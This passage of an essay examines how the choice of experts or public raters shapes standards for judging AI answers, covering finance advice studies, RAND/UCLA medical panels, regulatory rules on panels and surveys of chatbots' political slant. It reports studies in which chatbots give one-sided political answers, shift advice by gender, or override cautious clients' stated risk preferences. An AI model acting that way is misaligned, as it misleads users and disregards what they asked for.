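Copying one firm's judgment is easy to defend when the firm is also the user. "Relevant" then means relevant to Bridgewater, and its investors are the best authority on that. If the model filters out an article they wanted, they can find out and correct the labels. Other investors don't need to agree with them. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's own version of the post, says that beating the market requires "differentiated judgment and taste", so a standard that other firms would reject may be an advantage.

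The same labels would suit other people badly. Bridgewater's experts treated an article about a small company's first sale of shares as financially relevant but uninteresting, because the firm invests based on broad economic trends. An employee of the small company who owns some of its shares would want to read the article. Bridgewater has not offered the model as an adviser to the public, and its post includes a legal notice that the content does not take into account readers' needs, objectives or tolerances.

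OpenAI offers financial guidance to the public through ChatGPT. More than 200 million people a month ask it about budgets, investments and other money matters, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). In May 2026 the company began letting some American subscribers connect their bank and investment accounts. More than 50 finance professionals from unnamed "leading institutions" evaluated the feature and graded ChatGPT's answers using criteria that OpenAI had developed with experts. The default model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored 79 out of 100. The score combines the accuracy of the answers with the professionals' view of their quality, and OpenAI doesn't report the two separately.

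The sample answer in OpenAI's announcement shows why separate figures would help. A user asks for a plan to save a little more, and ChatGPT suggests capping restaurant spending at $450 a month, for an estimated saving of $150 to $250. But the user had spent about $1,620 on dining in a little over three months, or roughly $500 a month, so the cap would save only about $50. Based on the spending listed in the answer, all the suggested limits together would save roughly $235 to $345 a month, less than half of the stated $705. Any finance professional who checked the sums would mark the answer down for that. Whether the user should eat out less to save more is a value judgment, and professional qualifications help much less with that.

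### The same facts, different advice

The choice of how much to invest in stocks mixes facts and values in a way that simple arithmetic can separate. A standard rule, which the economist Robert Merton helped to develop in the late 1960s, is:

share held in stocks = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more stocks should earn each year than a safe investment. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how much returns swing from year to year. Experts can study both. Risk aversion is how strongly a person dislikes uncertainty about their wealth, and it differs from person to person.

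Suppose every expert on a panel expects an excess return of 4% and volatility of 16%. The variance is 0.16 × 0.16, or 0.0256. For a risk aversion of 2, the rule gives 0.04 ÷ (2 × 0.0256), or about 78%. The middle column below expresses each level of risk aversion as the price a person would pay to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower their wealth by 10%.

| Risk aversion | Would pay to avoid the coin toss | Share in stocks |
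|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1% of their wealth | 78% |
| 4 | about 2% | 39% |
| 8 | nearly 4% | 20% |

Three experts with these preferences could agree on every fact about the market and still give very different advice if each recommended what they would do themselves. A company that averaged their recommendations would tell users to hold 46% in stocks. If it averaged their risk aversion first and then applied the rule, it would tell them to hold 33%. If it used the middle expert's view, it would tell them to hold 39%. Facts about the stock market could not determine which of these methods the company should use.

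The resulting default could be poor for people unlike the panel. Under this rule, the expected gain from stocks rises in proportion to the share held, but the penalty for risk rises with the square of the share. Anyone who holds more than twice their ideal share is therefore worse off, by their own preferences, than if they owned no stocks. For a person with a risk aversion of 8, that limit is about 39%, so a default of 46% would be worse for them than keeping everything in safe savings.

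Experts also disagree about the facts. At a risk aversion of 4, an expert who expects an excess return of 3% would recommend 29% in stocks, while one who expects 5% would recommend 49%. Evidence can narrow that gap only slowly, because with volatility of 16%, even 25 years of returns leave a standard error of about 3 percentage points on the average yearly return. The rule is also a simplification. Fuller models lower the share for people who are older or have insecure incomes, but they still need a figure for risk aversion.

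### Advisers who recommend what they own

Experts could in principle apply a client's tastes instead of their own, but evidence from Canada suggests that many advisers do this only partly. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) used records from four large financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. It tested how well traits such as risk tolerance, age, income and investment horizon predicted the share of each client's portfolio in stocks.

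Advisers did adjust portfolios to their clients' risk tolerance. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. But all the recorded client traits together explained only 12% of the variation in that share between clients. Adding the adviser's identity raised that to 30%. Replacing an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk with one at the 75th raised the client's share in risky assets by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients.

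Clients who take more risk might choose advisers who do the same, which would produce the same pattern. To test this, the researchers followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or resigned. Their portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. An adviser's own investments also strongly predicted those of the clients. The 12% may understate how much advisers knew about their clients, since a form records attitudes to risk imprecisely, but the forced switches are good evidence that advisers influenced what their clients held.

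Advisers can also give poor advice that they sincerely believe. Many earn commissions on the funds they sell, so poor advice may look like self-interest. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested whether self-interest explains such advice by comparing advisers' own investment accounts with their clients'. Their data covered more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two Canadian institutions between 1999 and 2013.

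The advisers invested much as their clients did. Both groups bought funds that had recently done well and strongly preferred expensive, actively managed ones. After fees and an adjustment for risk, both trailed market benchmarks by about 3% a year. The advisers' own funds charged slightly more than their clients' (2.44% a year against 2.35%), and advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry.

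A company recruiting a finance panel might exclude people with conflicts of interest, or prefer those who follow their own advice, and still hire many who believe in expensive funds. If most of the panel shared that belief, a model trained on their answers would pass the bias on to users. But unlike a taste for risk, the belief is a factual mistake, so the company could check the panel's advice on fees against investment returns before training on it.

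The Canadian advisers sold mutual funds and had no legal duty to put clients first, so they may differ from the professionals OpenAI consulted.

### A broader panel for finance and law

Hiring from many firms should at least dilute any one firm's habits. Scale AI, the data company that helped supply InstructGPT's labellers, took this approach for a public test called *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 questions and 19,356 grading criteria for finance and law. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience.

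Each expert wrote questions based on their own work or their clients' enquiries, along with a rubric whose criteria were each worth between −10 and 10 points. A second expert reviewed and edited both. The questions are all in English and, according to an automatic classification, concern 114 countries and dependencies, though the experts did not necessarily come from all of these places.

An independent expert then judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and approved 93.9% of them. But approving a colleague's criterion is easier than arriving at it independently. For example, two experts might approve each other's rubrics for a retirement question even though one rubric stressed growth and the other safety.

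On 101 of the tasks, two experts separately graded the same answers against the same criteria. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.589, higher than the just under 0.4 for HealthBench's physicians. Akyürek and colleagues had told the experts to write criteria that most readers would apply in the same way, which probably helped. But as with Forum AI's rules, graders could easily agree on whether an answer "recommends holding no more than 40% in stocks" while disagreeing about whether that is good advice.

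PRBench also provides limited evidence about advice to ordinary savers, since 74% of its finance questions are posed from an expert's standpoint. One example is how a bank can meet its minimum for liquid assets after a bond market shock. In questions like this, a regulator sets the goal and the experts only have to say how to reach it.

### How much risk chatbots recommend

Several studies have directly measured how risky chatbots' advice is. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports an experiment in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the AI set-ups were more cautious than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2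 closely matched the advisers.

The researchers estimated that £100,000 would grow to about £230,700 over 20 years under the average adviser's recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI's. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would cut the first figure to about £190,300, removing nearly all of the difference. The researchers concluded that most of the AI tools were too cautious, because the safer portfolios did little to reduce volatility in the long run. That is a reasonable objection to those portfolios, but the advisers' average is a weaker guide to the right level of risk. The study also found that advisers projected their own preferences onto clients, particularly when they recommended riskier portfolios.

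Older models differed in risk tolerance even without a client description. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) asked three models to complete a broker's risk questionnaire 100 times each as an individual investor. GPT-4o averaged 24.7 on risk tolerance, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 averaged about 20. When the researchers assigned them an attitude to risk, all three scored around 10 as a "risk-averse" person and well over 30 as a "risk-seeking" one.

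Real users leave out some details about themselves when they ask for advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests, then used GPT-5.2's replies to simulate lifetimes of saving and investing. More than 99% of the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the share they held in stocks fell with age after 45. For most respondents, this was closer to what economic theory recommends than their current behaviour.

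GPT-5.2 advised women, and people who knew less about finance, to hold a smaller share in stocks. About two-thirds of the gap between men and women came from differences in what they wrote. The other third appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that some difference may be justified, because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk, but that no accepted benchmark shows how much. Without one, a panel would have to decide how much of the gap training should remove.

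Chatbots may recommend much riskier investments when people ask them to pick stocks. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all recommended too few assets to spread risk properly. One version of ChatGPT put 18% to 20% of its portfolio into the chipmaker Nvidia. Most finance experts would object to that whatever their own attitude to risk, because holding more companies could reduce the risk without lowering the expected return.

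### Letting the user decide

A panel's taste for risk need not matter much if a chatbot asks users about their own and follows their answers. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues offer some support for this in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found that the models could generally give suitable advice that took account of the investor's characteristics.

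Models do respond to a client's stated attitude to risk, perhaps too strongly. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four of OpenAI's models 1,000 invented client profiles and measured which details best predicted the recommended portfolios. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight in most of the models, far more than age or investment horizon, while income hardly counted. For GPT-5.4, the most capable model, the weight was spread more widely across the details.

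People often change their answers about financial risk, which can change the investment advice AI models give them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used an American survey that asked the same people about financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Of the four possible answers, ranging from taking substantial risks to taking none, 41% of people chose a different one the second time. The researchers gave seven current models the details of 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer about risk. When the answer changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by no more than about 4 points.

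Some people had probably changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But the advice changed by a similar amount overall when the researchers used a smaller European study that retested people after six months with no crisis in between.

Telling the models that such answers are unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also led them to move cautious clients towards a generic middle allocation, against the clients' stated preferences. For people who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. By the rule given earlier, that is like lowering their risk aversion from about 39 to about 7.

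A follow-up question worked much better. Bakshi and colleagues showed the models a client's earlier answer and a new one that differed by one level. When the models gave advice immediately, the share they recommended putting in stocks moved by 33.5 points on average. In another version, where the adviser asked about the change and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the share moved by only 1.9 points. If the client said the change was deliberate, the models followed it in full.

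The researchers wrote both the question and the clients' clear replies, so this shows that models can use the information but not that they would ask for it. OpenAI's sample answer is weak evidence that they may not, because ChatGPT produced the entire savings plan without first asking what the money was for. A developer could train a model to ask more often, for example by adding a criterion to the rubric. PRBench already counts clarifying questions as one way of handling uncertainty.

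Even a model that always asks how much risk a user will take has to turn the answer into a percentage of stocks. Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households to each model at every point on a scale of willingness to take risk, from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended share of stocks by about 5.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 7.8 for Mistral Large 4. A user who answered 7 instead of 3 would hold about 21 points more in stocks on Claude's advice and 31 points more on Mistral's. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age, wealth or investment horizon.

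## Clinical panels: what happened when the members changed

OpenAI, Forum AI and Bridgewater each relied on one group of experts for a given task, so their results don't show how the standard would have differed with other members. Measuring that takes at least two panels answering the same questions. Medical researchers have made such comparisons since the early 1990s. They gave each panel much the same list of patients, followed the same procedure and compared the verdicts. Any difference came mostly from who the members were or from chance.

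Most of this work used the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to find out how often patients had operations they did not need, and how often patients who needed an operation went without. They could not rely on clinical trials alone, because many procedures had few good trials and the existing ones covered too few kinds of patient.

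### How the RAND/UCLA method works

In the method described in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001), researchers first summarise the published evidence on a procedure, such as heart bypass surgery. With clinicians' help, they also list imaginary patients, called indications, who differ in symptoms, medical history and test results. Lists have ranged from about 200 indications to more than 3,000.

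The researchers then recruit a panel, typically of nine people, though seven to 15 can work. They ask medical societies for nominations and look for respected specialists with no conflicts of interest, drawn from different regions and kinds of practice. Fitch and colleagues suggest avoiding people who are domineering or known for rigid views. That probably improves the discussion, but it also gives the organisers some control over which opinions the panel hears.

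Each member rates every indication at home on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means the expected harms of the procedure greatly outweigh its benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. Members are asked to imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital, and to ignore cost. The panel then meets for a day or two. Members see their own ratings beside the spread of everyone else's, discuss the cases on which they differ, and rate the whole list again in private. The moderator does not push them to agree, because the meeting is meant to clear up misunderstandings and leave real differences of opinion in place.

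Two rules turn the second ratings into a verdict:

- A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate" for that patient, 4 to 6 makes it "uncertain", and 1 to 3 makes it "inappropriate".
- If the panel disagrees, the verdict is "uncertain" whatever the median. On a nine-member panel, the usual definition of disagreement is that at least three members rate the indication from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9.

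"Appropriate" means that the benefits exceed the harms by enough to make the procedure worth doing. A single rating from 1 to 9 therefore combines a factual estimate of the benefits and harms with a value judgment about how they compare.

An invented example shows how membership can change a verdict when nobody changes their mind. Suppose surgeons favour an operation, cardiologists are lukewarm and family doctors are doubtful:

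| Panel | Ratings | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three surgeons, three cardiologists, three family doctors | 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 6 | Uncertain |
| Six surgeons, three cardiologists | 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 | 7 | Appropriate |

The rule used to define disagreement can affect a panel's verdict as much as its membership does. Fitch and colleagues describe a set of 12 ratings for a procedure, of which eight fell between 1 and 3 and four were 7 or 8. Under the usual rule, this counted as disagreement, so the verdict was "uncertain". Under a newer formula, based on how widely the middle ratings are spread, there was no disagreement and the verdict was "inappropriate".

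### Panels chosen in the same way

Two panels may give different verdicts because of who happened to be picked. To measure this effect, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three panels for coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or by widening an artery) and three for hysterectomy (removal of the womb). Each panel had nine members from several specialties, drawn at random from the same list of nominees, and the three panels for each procedure rated the same patients.

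| Judgment | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure is inappropriate, or not | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure is necessary, or not | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate, or not | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

"Necessary" is a stricter verdict than "appropriate", and means that it would be wrong not to offer the procedure.

Agreement in the first row looks much better as a percentage than as a kappa. The two figures imply that each panel called the heart procedure inappropriate for only about one patient in 20. When one panel called it inappropriate for a patient, another panel would have agreed only a little over half the time.

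For hysterectomy, two of the panels agreed with each other 88% of the time, while the third agreed with them only 70% and 74% of the time. Nothing about its recruitment distinguished the third panel from the others. If the researchers had convened it alone, they could not have known that its verdicts were unusual.

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients' records. The share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, so the strictest panel found about twice as many as the most lenient. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that such criteria may help to compare groups of patients but "should not by themselves be used to direct care for individual patients", and individual advice is what people ask chatbots for.

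Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are more consistent when they have solid evidence, since trials of heart procedures were much stronger than those of hysterectomy. The percentages fit that explanation, but the kappas for inappropriate use were almost identical. The heart panels were most clearly successful at recognising patients who definitely needed treatment. That would be encouraging for using panels to judge a chatbot's advice on when to call an ambulance, but less so for judging its advice on which treatments to avoid.

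### Panels from different specialties

Drawing members at random from a balanced list should make panels differ only by chance, but changing the kinds of expert on a panel can shift its verdicts consistently in one direction.

*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that RAND convened in 1990 and 1991. Both rated the use of spinal manipulation (moving the joints of the spine by hand) to treat low back pain. One panel was all chiropractors, who provide most of this treatment in the United States, and the other was mixed. Both panels rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate, but the chiropractors were more likely to call manipulation appropriate.

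*Congruence Between Decisions To Initiate Chiropractic Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain* (Shekelle, Coulter and colleagues, 1998) reports that the mixed panel had three chiropractors, three spine surgeons, a neurologist, an internist and a family doctor. Four of the nine performed manipulation themselves, so the panel was hardly hostile to the treatment. A panel with no chiropractors might have differed more from the all-chiropractor one. The comparison is also imperfect because panels can amend the list of indications when they meet, so they may end up answering slightly different questions. The mixed panel's final list had 1,550 indications, while the chiropractors rated 1,570, according to *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992).

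Discussion at the meeting reduced disagreement within the mixed panel from 37% of the indications to 12%, according to Dynamic Chiropractic's *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*, a talk by the project's leader, Paul Shekelle. A panel of cardiologists and heart surgeons had ended with disagreement on 18%. Shekelle also pointed out that the researchers had never specified what to compare manipulation with. One member might have had bed rest and painkillers in mind and another surgery, so two people who agreed about manipulation could still have rated it differently. The panel also did not consider patients' preferences.

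Its final verdicts were 7% appropriate, 33% uncertain and 60% inappropriate. These are percentages of a list that included many rare and dangerous conditions, so they are a poor guide to ordinary practice. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the criteria to 859 patients whom chiropractors had treated, 46% of the treatments were appropriate, 25% uncertain and 29% inappropriate. The same caution applies to tests of chatbots, because a different panel might change many verdicts on unusual questions with little effect on most users, or change one verdict on a very common question and affect millions.

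Surgeons showed the same tendency as chiropractors. Fitch and colleagues cite a 1992 comparison by Leape and colleagues, in which an all-surgeon panel rated carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a blocked artery in the neck, as appropriate more often than a mixed panel did. They also cite 1996 work by Kahan and colleagues comparing the ratings of different specialists on the same panels. Doctors who performed a procedure gave it the highest average ratings, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors.

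Mixing specialties can hide these differences as well as balance them. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* examined a panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Across 782 indications, the vascular surgeons' average appropriateness rating was 5.1 and the other doctors' was 4.5. For the 221 indications where the panel also considered whether surgery was necessary, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. A reader who saw only the panel's final verdicts would not know that the two groups disagreed. Nor would a reader see such disagreement in a rubric score or an ideal answer that doesn't show who objected to it.

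*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 studies that compared members of the same group and 30 that compared groups. Specialty was the only characteristic with a clear general effect. People who perform a procedure tend to favour it. The review also found that people whose own work was subject to a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Groups from different countries did not differ in any consistent direction. Nationality can still matter, because a Japanese panel and a Brazilian one may need different emergency numbers even if neither generally favours treatment more than the other.

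In HealthBench, physicians' specialties made no reliable difference to their verdicts, which seems to contradict this. But those physicians applied criteria that had already been written, while the doctors on RAND's panels decided whether a treatment was worth having, and some of them provided it for a living. If specialty preferences affected HealthBench, they more likely did so when physicians wrote and weighted the criteria.

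### Separating luck from specialty

Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) point out in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* that much of the earlier research treated each panel member's ratings as independent of one another, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. A panel of nine that rates 1,500 indications produces 13,500 ratings, but they come from only nine people, and a member who likes a treatment will rate it highly again and again.

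Their own experiment in England allowed for this. It had 346 participants in 20 groups, some with only general practitioners (GPs) and others with both GPs and mental health professionals. Participants rated antidepressants and three forms of psychological therapy as treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain across 64 scenarios.

For chronic fatigue, mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher than GPs did on the nine-point scale, and behavioural therapy about 0.6 points higher. GPs rated antidepressants about 0.3 points higher than mental health professionals did. Age and sex had smaller effects. For example, only women rated treatments more favourably when told to assume ideal rather than realistic resources.

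The published estimates also allow a rough comparison between the effects of chance and specialty on a panel's ratings. After the researchers allowed for profession, age and sex, participants still differed in their general enthusiasm for treatment, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Over a long list of scenarios, the average ratings of two panels of nine from the same profession would typically differ by about 0.4 points by chance. Replacing GPs with mental health professionals would move the average rating of cognitive behavioural therapy by three times as much. On any single scenario, two panels from the same profession would typically differ by about 0.85 points by chance, because people also react differently to particular cases.

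GPs and mental health professionals still differed after the discussion. Between rounds, participants moved about 0.3 points towards the group's median for every point they had been away from it. But mental health professionals also shifted slightly more in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy than GPs did. Together, these estimates imply that a gap of 1.2 points before the discussion would be about 1 point afterwards.

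Fewer than one in 10 of the people invited took part, so the volunteers may have had stronger views than their colleagues. But they were closer to ordinary practitioners than the eminent specialists on RAND's panels were, and profession still mattered most.

### Whether the enthusiasts were right

Surgeons may rate surgery highly because they see more of the patients who have had it and know better how well it works. They may also have chosen their specialty because they believed in surgery, or have grown used to a treatment that pays their salary. Comparisons between panels cannot separate these explanations, so they do not show whether surgeons overrate surgery. The Canadian financial advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves show that people can sincerely believe in a product they earn money from and still be wrong about it.

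Hutchings and Raine recommend groups with several specialties because they can consider a wider range of opinions. That is a good reason, but a wider range does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. In the English experiment, the groups' verdicts matched the research evidence for only 51% of 192 scenarios, and GP-only groups matched it more often than mixed ones. Groups given a summary of the research also did better than those without one. For some questions, giving a panel better evidence may therefore help more than changing its members.

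Later evidence about patients can test a panel more directly. Fitch and colleagues describe two such tests. In one, heart patients who met a panel's criteria for a necessary procedure were less likely to die if they had received it, after adjustment for other differences between the patients. In the other, researchers rechecked a 1984 panel's verdicts on carotid endarterectomy after six more randomised trials had appeared. The trials confirmed the verdicts on 44 indications and contradicted none.

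This is impressive, since only one such trial existed when the panel met. But the 44 indications covered only about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and the trials could not test the panel's verdicts on the rest. Trials are also more likely to settle clear cases than borderline ones, where a change of members would matter most. A panel can therefore be right in every case that is later checked, even if many of its other verdicts would have been different with different members.

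### When the panel supplies the answers for a medical AI

The choice of panel can also change how good a medical AI appears to be. An early example is a 2018 study of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared two ways of grading retinal photographs. Ophthalmologists decided by majority vote, while retinal specialists reached a verdict by discussing the images they disagreed on.

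The ophthalmologists' vote identified only 83.8% of the cases of moderate or worse disease in the specialists' agreed verdicts. The algorithm identified 97.1%, but it also wrongly flagged 7.7% of the other images, compared with 1.9% for the vote. If the vote had been the reference standard, the algorithm would have been marked wrong each time it correctly flagged a case that the ophthalmologists had missed. The two human verdicts differed most often because the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease.

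The specialists had more relevant training and also discussed the images, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. The researchers also used a small set of the agreed verdicts to tune the algorithm. Its score for separating moderate or worse disease from milder cases rose from 0.934 to 0.986, where 1 is perfect, but the researchers had also given it sharper images.

Retinal scans suit this method because a microaneurysm is either there or not, and a specialist can point to it. Treatment decisions leave more room for opinion. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues asked 11 intensive care consultants at one Glasgow hospital to rate how ill the same patients were, and trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. When they ran the 11 models on patients from another hospital's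 database, the average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.26. The models agreed less about which patients were ready to leave intensive care than about which were likely to die.

All 11 consultants worked in the same specialty at the same hospital, so a company would have been equally justified in hiring any of them. Combining their ratings by majority vote did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers got better models when they first left out consultants whose ratings a model could not learn to predict. This may remove careless raters, but it could also remove a consultant whose reasoning is sound but too subtle for the model to learn.

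The 2026 Japanese revision of HealthBench was a similar test, this time with chatbots. The new physicians' changes altered many individual verdicts but barely affected the ranking of the models. This fits Shekelle and colleagues' advice to use panels' criteria for comparing groups, not for deciding individual cases.

### The rules medicine adopted for its panels

Medical organisations have responded to these problems with rules on who may sit on a panel and what it must disclose. The best known in the United States are in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), by the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine. Its standards say that a guideline panel should:

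- include clinicians from several disciplines, experts in research methods and people whom the guideline will affect
- involve a current or former patient, and a patient advocate or a representative of a patients' organisation, at least when it chooses its questions and reviews its draft
- have a chair without conflicts of interest, and allow members with conflicts to form no more than a minority
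- require members to sell investments in companies that the guideline could affect, and to stay off those companies' advisory boards
- give its funders no role in writing the guideline

Under the standards, the commercial interests that candidates are asked to declare include company shares, fees, and services that provide a substantial part of a clinician's income. A surgeon who rates surgery would therefore have an interest to declare. The institute did not try to exclude such clinicians, since a panel on surgery without surgeons would lack essential knowledge.

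Experts with financial ties to a company seem more likely to favour its products, but the evidence is weaker than the rules might suggest. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues pooled the available studies in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (2020). Guidelines whose authors had financial ties to a drug or device company were 26% more likely to recommend its product. However, the four studies covered only 86 guidelines, and the result was compatible with anything from a 7% lower chance to a 69% higher one. When the researchers added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the estimate was again 26%, with a range of 9% to 44%. This is still only an association. Companies may seek out experts who already like their products, in which case banning payments wouldn't change the experts' opinions.

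None of the AI panels described earlier would clearly meet the institute's standards. OpenAI selects its own clinicians, pays them and decides how to use their work, so the funder has the largest role. Some of Forum AI's experts own part of a business that sells evaluations to the companies it grades. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute wrote its standards for guidelines that doctors everywhere might follow. A company's private tests have no official standing, although a chatbot's answers may reach more patients than most guidelines do.

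The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, focuses on disclosure. In 2012 it issued guidance, reissued in 2022, on software that helps radiologists find abnormalities in scans. When clinicians' readings serve as the reference standard, the FDA recommends that manufacturers tell it how many clinicians took part, their qualifications and experience, the instructions and patient information they received, and the criteria they applied. If there were several clinicians, the manufacturer should also explain how it combined their readings and dealt with inconsistencies. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general, in which it also asks manufacturers how they established the reference standard and how much the clinicians' assessments varied.

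These recommendations are for companies that want to sell a device, and the full answers go to the regulator, not to patients. They do not apply to a company that tests a general chatbot for its own purposes. Still, the list is short and would take such a company little effort to follow, since it must already know the answers. Forum AI and OpenAI have already published some of these answers.

Even if a company answered all the FDA's questions in full, the answers would describe only the panel it used. Shekelle and colleagues paid for three hysterectomy panels, which is how they discovered that one was unusual. An AI company could make a similar comparison on a smaller scale. It could give a few hundred of its questions to a second panel recruited in the same way and a third from a different specialty, then publish how often the verdicts changed.

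## Asking the public instead of experts

A second expert panel would show how much a company's standard depends on whom it hired, but professionals would still be setting the standard. Some researchers, including teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, have instead asked ordinary people to judge whether chatbots' political answers are slanted and to say how a model should behave. Others have compared laypeople's judgments of news with those of professional fact-checkers.

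### Readers' ratings of political slant

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), the largest study of slant, put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models. A sample of 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them, and judged which way they leaned. Each person made 18 assessments, for a total of 180,126. Participants also suggested other questions, and the researchers added some of them.

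Respondents saw nearly all the answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company advertises them as unbiased. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral.

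Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive evidence of a slant, because people tend to find their own side's views neutral. In one answer, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents rated it as left-leaning.

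The researchers tested an instruction to take a neutral stance, without retraining any model. The models then used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and respondents found the answers less slanted and better. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models.

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay that covers models released up to late summer 2025, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers rated as unslanted. This is some evidence against the concern that asking users what they like would produce chatbots that flatter each side. But if the same people judged both slant and quality, some may have called an answer fair because they liked it.

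### How the wording of the test matters

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked newer models the study's questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. This time a reporter classified the answers, and they were limited to 30 words each.

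*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a repeat of the test under different conditions, with AI judges classifying the answers. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own test | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
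| No standing instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No standing instructions, fringe questions left out | 15.8% | 0% |

One of the fringe questions was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, an idea few Republicans support. One of the standing instructions was not to give "the essay" a title. Removing the word "essay" seemed to make answers more balanced, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

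The original study used the same instructions with a higher word limit, so it may have shown respondents more one-sided answers than people see in ordinary conversations. If so, its results could give a misleading picture of the product even if ten thousand readers judged those answers accurately.

Under a stricter scoring in the same reply, the answers also showed more slant than the last row suggests. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers to the mainstream questions, even though it usually presented both sides. Claude showed such a preference in 29.5% of its answers.

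### Perceived slant and expert-judged neutrality

Hall has worked on both ways of judging political answers. In his essay, he proposed basing a model's default outlook on the views of the American people and warned against an "expert"-driven monoculture about what counts as evidence or truth. According to his Hoover Institution biography, he also advises Forum AI, which wants experts to judge the hardest political questions.

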